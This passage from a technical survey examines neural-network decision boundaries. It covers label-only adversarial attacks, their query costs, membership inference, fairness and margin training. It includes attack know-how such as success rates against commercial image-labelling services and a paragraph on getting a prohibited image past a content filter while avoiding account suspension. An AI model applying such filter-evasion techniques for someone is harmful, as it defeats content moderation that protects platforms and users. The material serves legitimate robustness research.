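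The Boundary Attack's drawback is the number of queries it needs. On ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool and 16,000 of each for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of the reduction in distance happens much earlier, though. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image looked like a cat to people, but the network still labelled it a dalmatian.

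### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away every failed step, but a failure is informative too, since it shows on which side of the boundary the tested point lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. Starting from any input with a wrong label, their attack repeats these steps:

1. Bisect between the current point and x to find a point x′ just outside the boundary.
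2. Test B points at a tiny distance r from x′ in random directions, and estimate the normal as (1/B) Σ φ(x′ + ru) u. Each u is a random vector of length 1, and φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
3. Step outwards from x′ along the estimated normal. In round t, the step is the current distance from x divided by √t. If the label there is right, halve the step until it is wrong.

The formula works because each test usually adds a vector that points outwards. If u points outwards, the label is usually wrong and the formula adds u. If u points inwards, the label is usually right and the formula adds −u, which points outwards. The sideways parts of these vectors are random and tend to cancel.

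Stepping away from the boundary helps because the next bisection, straight towards x, reaches the boundary at a different place. For example, the point (1.2, 0.8) on the ellipse is at distance 0.8 from x = (1.2, 0). An outward step of 0.8 along the exact normal leads to (1.481, 1.549), and bisection from there back towards x ends at (1.335, 0.745). This single round reduces the distance to 0.757, about halfway to the true minimum of 0.721.

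With labels alone, the normal is only an estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction approaches the true normal as r shrinks, but any one estimate is noisy. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the two. For a classifier whose answers never vary, it comes to

1/√(1 + π(n − 1)/(2B)).

For n = 3,072 and B = 100, the cosine is about 0.14, so the estimate is 82 degrees from the true normal. The cosine is still roughly eight times that of a single random direction. Reaching a cosine of 0.82 would take 10,000 tests. HopSkipJump starts with B = 100 and increases it in proportion to √t, so a budget of 1,000 queries allows about five rounds.

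Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks by median L2 distance:

| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

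On ImageNet, HopSkipJump found a smaller distance with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. HopSkipJump's estimate fell by a factor of almost 12 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries and had not settled after 25,000. A distance from a label-only attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many queries were used.

With enough queries, HopSkipJump can rival attacks that use gradients. It fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network on 11.0% of the images using 50,000 queries and a perturbation of L-infinity size 0.3, while an iterative gradient attack fooled the network on 7.4%. HopSkipJump also works against defensive distillation, which makes gradients vanish.

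### Where the search can stop

Chen and colleagues prove that HopSkipJump's steps converge to a stationary point, where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. Their proof assumes two classes, smooth scores and access to the exact gradient, so it does not cover gradients estimated from labels alone. Even with the exact gradient, a stationary point may not be the boundary point nearest to x.

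On the ellipse, for example, the points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are both stationary when distance is measured from (1.2, 0). They are 0.8 and 3.2 away, but the nearest boundary points are 0.721 away. As with the gradient attacks, a small push off the axis is enough to escape the stationary points, and here the noise in the estimated normal provides that push.

A local minimum is harder to escape. If the original input is moved up slightly, to (1.2, 0.1), the nearest boundary point is (1.52, 0.65), at a distance of 0.636. The lower side has a local minimum at (1.71, −0.52), 0.802 away. An attack that converges there overestimates the distance by 26%.

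This happens in real networks too. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, each run ended at one of two minima. Their distances were similar, so either would have done as an estimate in that case. Restarting from several points is a simple precaution, but each restart takes as many queries as the first run.

### Searching over directions

Another family of attacks, called ray search, looks for the direction from x in which the boundary is closest, instead of moving a point along the boundary. For each direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance from x to the first wrong label in that direction. The smallest value of f is d(x). From (1.2, 0) on the ellipse, f is 0.8 to the right, 0.8 straight up and 3.2 to the left. Its minimum, 0.721, is about 56 degrees above the horizontal.

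The OPT attack estimates the slope of f by measuring f in slightly different directions. Each measurement needs a full bisection, which takes many queries. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, OPT reached median distances of 33.60, 13.91 and 5.26 at the three query counts in the table above. Its median distance was smaller than the Boundary Attack's at first but larger by 20,000 queries.

Sign-OPT checks only whether the boundary is nearer in the new direction, which takes one query. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that the attack goes a distance f(θ) in the new direction and checks the label there. On the ellipse, the boundary is 0.8 away to the right. Going the same distance but tilted upwards by 10 degrees leads to (1.988, 0.139), just outside the ellipse. The label there is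 wrong, so the boundary must be nearer in the tilted direction. Sign-OPT combines many such results, typically 200, into an estimate of the slope.

RayS works in L-infinity and considers only directions whose entries are all 1 or −1. This norm measures only the largest change to any entry, so changing every entry by the full limit makes the perturbation no larger than changing one. The smallest perturbation therefore often has this form, and for a straight boundary at least one smallest perturbation always does. The first section's example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), has four such directions. The boundary is 20/7 away along (−1, −1), which is the exact L-infinity distance, and 20 away along (1, −1). The other two directions never reach it.

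An image with 3,072 values has 2³⁰⁷² of these directions, so RayS cannot try them all. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, RayS starts with a direction whose entries are all 1 and flips the signs of large blocks, then of progressively smaller ones. It keeps a flip if the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Flipping whole blocks makes sense for images because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

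### Where the recent savings come from

Xu and colleagues add momentum to ray search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the slope slightly ahead of the current direction, at a point that depends on its previous steps. They also test versions that search a smaller space of perturbations and versions that use gradients from surrogates, which are separate networks trained for the same task. The table gives mean L2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet images on two networks, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer. QEBA, from 2020, is a version of HopSkipJump that searches a smaller space.

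| Attack | Added help | Inception-v4: 2,000 queries | Inception-v4: 10,000 | Swin: 2,000 | Swin: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | Momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | Smaller space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Momentum, smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
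| PARS-OPT | Momentum, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

These values are much larger than the medians Chen and colleagues report, partly because a few hard images can greatly raise a mean. The networks and image sizes also differ, so only comparisons within each table are reliable.

Momentum alone gives mixed results. At 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT beats Sign-OPT on Swin but is slightly worse on Inception-v4. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges faster than Sign-OPT if f is convex. But f depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, so it can be convex only if it is constant, meaning the boundary is equally far away in every direction. The theorem may explain why the design is promising, but the measurements are better evidence of how well it works.

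Searching a smaller space reduces the number of tests needed far more. ARS-OPT-S draws its random vectors from a space of 9,408 dimensions, while an Inception-v4 image has 268,203. By the cosine formula above, the same number of tests then gives an estimate about five times more accurate within that space. But the √(n/m) result implies that the smallest adversarial perturbation in a random space of this size is about five times larger than the smallest overall, which would cancel the improvement. The gain must therefore come from choosing a space that suits images. QEBA, for example, can restrict its search to low-frequency patterns, which vary smoothly across the image. The results suggest that such spaces contain much smaller adversarial perturbations than random ones.

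Surrogates help most when few queries are allowed. On Inception-v4, PARS-OPT reached a smaller mean distance with 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 10,000. However, it needs suitable surrogate networks to take gradients from, as well as the target model's labels. The result is still a valid upper bound, since the attack checks each perturbation on the target model.

A better starting direction can also save queries. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, starts with noise that has a similar mix of coarse and fine patterns to the image and takes no queries to generate. On ResNet-50, the mean L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.363 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then flips the signs of whole patches of the noise to avoid breaking up its structure.

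Liu and colleagues report how many of 200 ImageNet images each attack caused to be misclassified with a perturbation of L-infinity size at most 0.05. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two flips at a time without measuring the exact distance for each.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15% | 20.5% | 21% |
| RayS | 25% | 89.5% | 100% |
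| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack has a large lead at 100 queries, but it disappears by 5,000. These results are for a single perturbation size, and DPAttack stops as soon as it gets below that size, so they show one point on the robustness–perturbation curve, not the minimal distances.

The HopSkipJump row also looks too low. Chen and colleagues measured a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 for it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so it got below 0.05 on at least half of their images. Liu and colleagues' 21% may reflect different settings or a different version of the attack. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is more convincing because these attacks share DPAttack's basic method.

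Targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong class, are harder to start because far fewer directions lead to a chosen class than to any wrong class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a direction of 1s and −1s reaches the target class. On ImageNet, directions pointing roughly towards an image from an unrelated class did so 0.5% of the time, and directions towards an image from the target class did so 10% of the time. GuidedRay therefore makes many varied candidate directions from images of the target class, tests each with a single query, and starts RayS's search from the first one that works. A targeted success also gives an upper bound on d(x), but the bound is usually looser because the nearest wrong class may not be the target.

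### Attacks on deployed services

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two services from the company Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. The attack received only the top name for each image, and it counted any other name, or no name at all, as a success. For a few images, it found perturbations as small as those on ordinary ImageNet networks, with scores around 10⁻⁷. Most scores were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to distances at least 100 times larger, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise. Because the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance, these results can't show whether Clarifai's boundary was really farther away for those images or the attack stopped too early.

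Later attacks need far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With perturbations limited to an L-infinity size of 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, averaging about 20 queries per success. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. These services have many overlapping labels, so some successes may just replace one reasonable description of a picture with another.

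Whether a method is practical depends on how many queries it needs. Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack used on ResNet-50 would take about 11 hours for one image, and 1,000 queries would take 33 seconds. A service might also detect a long series of nearly identical images and block the sender.

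Some queries can be riskier than others. For example, a filter may block prohibited images and suspend an account after a few blocked uploads. An attacker trying to get a prohibited image past the filter has to find a similar image that passes, and only blocked queries risk suspension. In ten queries, bisection can locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the length of a line between the prohibited image and one that passes, but all ten may be blocked. Starting from the end that passes and moving in small steps risks only one blocked query, but it can take 1,023 queries. If two blocked queries are acceptable, 45 queries are enough. The attacker takes large steps until the first block, then returns to the last image that passed and continues in small steps.

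Estimating the normal is harder to adapt this way, because about half of the tests land on the blocked side. In a HopSkipJump run of 1,000 queries, the filter would block more than 400. An attack that needs the fewest queries overall may therefore be a bad choice against such a filter, and the query counts in the tables above don't show this.

### When the answers are random

So far we have assumed that the same input always receives the same label. Some classifiers give random answers, because of noise or because a defence adds randomness on purpose. You can't infer the distance from one wrong label in this case, since a classifier that errs at random 5% of the time will eventually mislabel x itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore define the boundary as the points where the classifier is equally likely to return the correct class and a rival class.

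Random answers are especially bad for bisection, because after one wrong answer all later queries search the wrong half of the line. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a bisection of 15 queries has only a 46% chance of avoiding every error. Majority votes over repeated queries reduce the problem but waste queries where the answer is already clear.

PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump for random classifiers, replaces bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped curve along the line. After each answer, it updates its estimates of the curve's centre, its steepness and the noise level, then makes the query that should be most informative. It uses these estimates to calculate how many tests it needs to estimate the normal as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. If the boundary is otherwise sharp, it needs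 about 23% more tests when 5% of the answers are wrong, and four times as many when 25% are wrong.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on MNIST by replacing a share of the labels at random. The table gives the median L2 distance divided by √n.

| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
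| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

With 10% of the labels replaced, HopSkipJump's distance estimate is six times as large as it is without noise. Majority voting helps, but at that noise level it uses more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still gives a distance twice as large.

They also tested defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that switched off random units in the network, added noise to the input, or cropped and resized the image at random. PopSkipJump's median distance on the defended networks was almost the same as HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. An attack could take a million queries at high noise levels, so the randomness made the boundary much harder to find but hardly moved it.

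## Where the boundary lies around training and test points

Attacks can measure the distance to a network's decision boundary at any stage of training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track this distance across epochs, or passes through the training data. At each epoch, they measured it for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images, in both L2 and L-infinity. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes.

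Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped in the first epoch, fell sharply over the next few, then fell more slowly, even when accuracy had almost stopped improving. A fully connected network on MNIST showed the same pattern, but the fall was small. Mickisch and colleagues report the trend for CIFAR-10 too, but left those results for a later version of the paper. They found that distance to the boundary did not differ significantly between training and test images.

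The fall in distance is surprising if you expect training to push the boundary away from the data. Overfitting is a poor explanation, because the distances fell while the test error was still falling. Small network size doesn't explain it either, because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues say they have no provable explanation.

An experiment with artificial data shows how the boundary can end up closer to the points than necessary. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained networks on points with two useful features. On the first feature, one class has the value *a* and the other has −*a*. On the second, the classes alternate in layers 10 units apart, so a boundary halfway between the layers would be 5 units from every point.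 When *a* was below 0.2, the network separated the layers and almost ignored the first feature. When *a* was above 0.5, it switched to a straight boundary across the first feature, which can be only about *a* from the points, although a much more distant boundary was available. Standard training rewards correct answers, and test accuracy was 100% with either boundary.

Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples from PGD, an iterative fixed-budget attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the distances now fell later and much less. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was nearly twice as large as under standard training, and the L-infinity distance rose steadily.

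The factor of two in the MNIST comparison could come largely from DeepFool, which Rony and colleagues found can overestimate distances nearly threefold on an adversarially trained MNIST network. DeepFool also gives only upper bounds, so the measured decline under standard training doesn't prove that the boundary was farther away early on. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their distances with other attacks and with formal proofs.

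Mickisch and colleagues also measured the smallest change that alters the predicted label of a misclassified image, which is positive even though d(x) is zero. Under both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they moved closer still as training continued. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training moves the boundary towards these images because the loss penalizes mistakes. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image is correctly classified but still very close to the boundary.

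Mislabelled training images can bring the boundary close in a similar way. Suppose the network learns the label "dog" for a photograph of a cat. For every other cat photograph x, d(x) is at most the distance from x to the mislabelled photograph, because the network classifies that photograph as a dog.

### In how many directions the boundary is close

d(x) describes only the nearest boundary point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far the boundary is in other directions. For each image, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, then for the smallest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

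For a linear classifier with ten classes, this search would find at most nine directions, because only nine boundaries separate the correct class from the others and any remaining direction would run parallel to all of them. A curved boundary can be close in many more directions. On the ellipse from the earlier sections, the nearest boundary point to (1.2, 0) is 0.721 away, up and to the right. The perpendicular direction, down and to the right, reaches the boundary after 0.746, only 3% farther.

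Paiton and colleagues found all 50 directions for every image. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, with the largest increases among the first few. The table shows how many of the 100 images had no label change within a given L2 distance, for a ResNet-50 with standard training and one with adversarial training. (Paiton and colleagues multiply these shares by each network's ordinary accuracy, and the table undoes this.)

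| L2 distance | Standard: nearest direction | Standard: tenth direction | Adversarially trained: nearest direction | Adversarially trained: tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The zeros are the most certain results, because the search succeeded for all 100 images. With standard training, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change of 0.5 or less was enough. A better attack could reduce the larger counts, but the gap between the networks is wide: at a distance of 0.5, the search failed for 72 images with adversarial training and for none with standard training.

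This is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random combinations of the 50 directions for each image, and the distances again grew smoothly. However, they counted only boundary points that were valid images. In some cases, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point for the standard network, and 60% for the adversarially trained one. In many of the other directions, there may be no valid image that reaches the boundary.

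The results were less extreme on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 test images. Most MNIST pixels are already close to pure black or white, which leaves little room to change them.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so they used networks with a smooth activation function. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between two test images, and adversarial training made it much flatter.

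Curvature also limits which boundary points can be nearest to an input. At (2, 0), the ellipse curves towards its centre as sharply as a circle of radius 0.5, so (2, 0) is the nearest boundary point only for inputs on the axis from (1.5, 0) onwards. Inputs further left on the axis have nearer boundary points above and below it.

The results were similar for a much larger network, a WideResNet-70. The training method affected distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy did. This conclusion is based on only four CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination of architecture and training method.

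### Which directions those are

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked what the close directions have in common. They modified DeepFool to search only within a chosen subspace and measured the L2 distance there. They tested it first on artificial points made of 100 numbers, where a single direction separates the classes and everything else is noise. The network classified every test point correctly. These were the median distances:

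| Where the perturbation could go | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Along the useful direction | 2.5 |
| Anywhere at right angles to it | 12.4 |
| Three random directions at right angles to it | 102 |
| Three random directions with no such limit | 27.9 |

The boundary is close along the direction that separates the classes and far away in other directions. The last row shows why this difference can be hard to see with random directions. They nearly always overlap a little with the separating direction, and even a small overlap greatly shortens the distance to the boundary.

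Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful in real photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images by frequency, from low (broad, smooth patterns) to high (fine detail). They measured the distance to the boundary from test images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

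These measurements alone could reflect the design of the network rather than the data. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, keeping the rest of the training the same. On MNIST and ImageNet, the directions in which the boundary was close and those in which it was distant largely swapped too.

They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The boundary then moved far away in high-frequency directions, and accuracy on the original test images fell by only about three percentage points. A few more epochs of training on the filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on the full images. By contrast, a network trained only on the full images classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly. Because these experiments changed the information in the training data,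 they are good evidence that this information causes the boundary to be close in some directions and not in others.

Adversarial training increased the distances most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training contained almost no high-frequency change, so the boundary moved most in directions where the training had hardly altered the images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small changes to the training points can stop the network from using some features at all.

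Changing very few training points is enough to move the boundary locally. In one experiment, 100 of a CIFAR-10 network's training images were replaced with DeepFool's adversarial versions, keeping the correct labels, and training continued. For those 100 images, the boundary moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation. It moved far less for 1,000 unaltered training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

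### Whether training points are farther away

If training can move the boundary away from individual points, a point's distance to the boundary might reveal whether the network trained on it. Finding this out is called membership inference, and it is a privacy risk. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that this person has cancer.

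Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured the distances with HopSkipJump, the label-only attack from the previous section, using up to 15,000 queries per image. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks on training sets of different sizes. In the most overfitted network, the average L2 distance was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for other images. The gap was smaller in networks that overfitted less.

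Both averages are upper bounds, so Li and Zhang also estimated lower bounds by adding random noise to each image many times. Strictly, these lower bounds apply to a smoothed classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. For the same network, they averaged 0.18 for training images and 0.09 for test images. Across 24 networks on four datasets, the training images had the larger average in 23 cases, though sometimes the difference was tiny, as in one case with averages of 0.1036 and 0.1032.

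Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, show how much of the signal is really about distance. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data, so one can guess that correctly classified images are training images and misclassified ones are not. If half of the images come from the training set, this guess is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

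Their distance attack also sets the distance of a misclassified image to zero, so measuring distance helps only if the attack is more accurate than this simple guess. The attack predicts that an image was in the training set if its L2 distance to the boundary exceeds a threshold, which the attacker tunes on a similar network.

| Network | Guess from mistakes alone | Guess from distance |
|---|---|---|
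| CIFAR-100, 30,000 training images | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, 1,000 training images | 53.2% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy was 67 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones, and this gap alone accounts for most of the attack's success. Using the distance to the decision boundary adds about 4.5 percentage points on both datasets.

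The gap therefore depends heavily on overfitting. Choquette-Choo and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 100 to 10,000, and every attack became weaker as the number grew. This may explain why Mickisch and colleagues, whose networks reached low error rates on both training and test images, saw no significant difference. DeepFool's upper bounds may also have been too loose to show a small gap.

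Even a real gap between the average distances of training and test points does little to show whether a particular image was in the training set. An attacker who wants to accuse a company of using a certain photograph needs a very low false positive rate. According to *OSLO* (2024), label-only attacks identify few training points at such rates, so the two groups of distances must overlap a great deal.

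Loose bounds matter less for membership inference than for other uses, because it needs only the order of the distances. Li and Zhang's attack worked well after 131 queries, when HopSkipJump was still far from the nearest boundary. At that point, a random CIFAR-10 training image had a larger measured distance than a random new image about 82% of the time. The distances themselves are much less reliable than their order. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that ordinary HopSkipJump missed the best known distance for more than half of the images. Trying every wrong class early in the search and then continuing with the nearest one fixed this for almost all of them.

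### Whether distance predicts accuracy on new data

For a support vector machine, theory links a large margin to good accuracy on new data. For deep networks, Jiang and colleagues had some success using margins measured in the hidden layers to predict the gap between training and test accuracy.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested whether networks with larger input-space distances between training images and the decision boundary are more accurate on test images. They used a public collection of 550 image networks in eight groups. Networks within each group were trained on the same data with different settings, and all had almost no training error. For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the L2 distance to the boundary over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

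They estimate the plain input distance with a single linear step, dividing the logit lead by the length of its gradient. This estimate is not a bound. They also tried the iterative DeepFool version, but it predicted accuracy less well.

They also tried what they call constrained margins, which allow perturbations only along the three to eight directions, depending on the dataset, in which the training images vary most. The table gives the rank correlation with test accuracy, where 1 means the same order, −1 the opposite order and 0 no relationship.

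| Distance | Average over eight groups | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| Constrained input | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| All hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that when two networks from the same group are compared, the one with the larger input distance is more accurate about 62% of the time. With constrained margins, this rises to 83%. In two of the eight groups, networks with larger input distances tended to be less accurate, so the plain distance does not reliably predict which network will be more accurate. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. It adds that distances in hidden layers are hard to compare across architectures, even after correcting for scale.

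Constrained margins may also not be comparable between shallow and deep networks, because the relationship between margin and accuracy differed with depth in five of the eight groups.

Mouton and colleagues argue that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that is not useful for classifying new images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues seem to say the opposite, that the boundary is close only in directions that help tell the classes apart. The two views are compatible if a direction can separate the classes even though the images hardly vary along it. For example, in the first section's task with vertical and horizontal lines, the difference in brightness separates the classes perfectly but accounts for very little of the variation between images.

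*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates the total extent of the boundary in chosen regions, such as the neighbourhood of the training data, rather than its distance from the data. Among convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with less boundary were more accurate. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks.

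### Differences between groups of people

An average distance can hide differences between groups in the data. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call such a difference robustness bias. For a group P and a perturbation size τ, it is the absolute difference between the share of correctly classified inputs in P with d(x) > τ and the same share among all other inputs. This compares the two groups' robustness–perturbation curves at τ.

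A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups and still show robustness bias, meaning that it is easier to fool on one group than on the other. Nanda and colleagues describe two classifiers that both label every point correctly. A change of size τ can fool the first on 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and the second on 30% of each group.

Nanda and colleagues measured how far images lie from the decision boundary in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. In almost all cases, some groups were closer to the boundary than others, including groups defined by race or gender. In one UTKFace example, an L2 change of 0.5 altered a network's prediction of age group for a photograph of a Black woman, but a change of the same size did not for a photograph of a white man. (They consider predicting age from faces a flawed task and use it only as an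 illustration.) Such a system could be less reliable for some people even if it is equally accurate for everyone on clean photographs.

Nanda and colleagues used DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which give upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. They point out that these bounds may not differ between groups in the same way as the true distances. If an attack works less well on one group, that group will look more robust than it is. For instance, a failed attack on the man's photograph would not prove that his photograph is farther from the boundary than the woman's.

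To prove that one group lies closer to the boundary than another, you need an upper bound on the distances for the closer group and a lower bound for the other. Suppose an attack finds perturbations of size 0.5 or less for 60% of the first group, and a proof for the same network rules them out for 70% of the second. Then at least 60% of the first group and at most 30% of the second are within 0.5 of the boundary, and a better attack can't change this. Nanda and colleagues compute lower bounds, but they use the same smoothing approach as Li and Zhang, so the bounds strictly apply to a smoothed classifier, not the network they attacked.

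Even proof that groups differ in their distance from the boundary wouldn't show why. Nanda and colleagues attribute such differences to both the distribution of the data and the complicated boundaries that deep networks learn. Measurements of a finished network can't separate these two causes. Separating them would require changing the data for one group, retraining the network and measuring again, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did with frequencies.

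## How training is made to push the boundary away

Training moves a network's decision boundary by changing its weights, but the data limit how far away the boundary can be. Suppose two points with different labels lie 2r apart and the classifier gets both right. Their distances to the boundary cannot both exceed r, because their midpoint is r from each and would then need both labels. The two distances also add up to at most 2r, so beyond some point the boundary can move away from one point only by moving towards the other. This holds in L1, L2 and L-infinity.

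Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections by finding the nearest training image with a different label for each training image. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between classes in each collection, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No classifier can give every training image an adversarial perturbation distance larger than half this value. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers some of ImageNet's classes.

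| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Ceiling | ε in typical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: one very noisy image and a pair of duplicates with conflicting labels. The ceiling for such a pair is zero, since any classifier gets one of the two wrong. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates. Apart from these images, every ceiling in the table is above the perturbation size that researchers usually test, though the SVHN ceiling is only about 50% above it.

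A classifier can in principle reach the upper limit on boundary distance. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class resists every perturbation smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

But using the rule requires knowing every input that could ever occur. If it were applied to the CIFAR-10 training set alone, every training image would be at least 0.106 from the boundary, but the rule might label new photographs badly. Large distances at training points are therefore easy to get but hard to combine with accuracy on new images. Yang and colleagues argue that robust networks lose accuracy because of current training methods rather than because the classes are too close together. Their measurements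 support this for these datasets but can't rule out closer pairs from different classes among uncollected images.

### Large-margin loss

Standard training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores at the training points and not directly on where the boundary is. Training on d(x) itself requires knowing how it changes with the weights, which is difficult because d(x) is computed by a search rather than a formula.

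Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replace it with the formula for a straight boundary. For the correct class y and a rival class j, their estimate of the distance is

(score of y − score of j) / ‖∇(score of y) − ∇(score of j)‖_q,

where the gradients are with respect to the input and q is the index of the dual norm. This is the length of DeepFool's first step. The loss then penalises any image whose estimated distance is below a target γ:

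penalty = max(0, γ − estimated distance).

The training loss either adds up the penalties for the rival classes or uses only the largest. With a target distance of γ = 1, a correctly classified image with an estimated distance of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.6, and one with an estimate of 1.3 has none. Estimates are negative for misclassified images, so an estimate of −0.4 gives a penalty of 1.4, because the boundary has to move 0.4 to reach the image and another 1 to be at the target distance from it.

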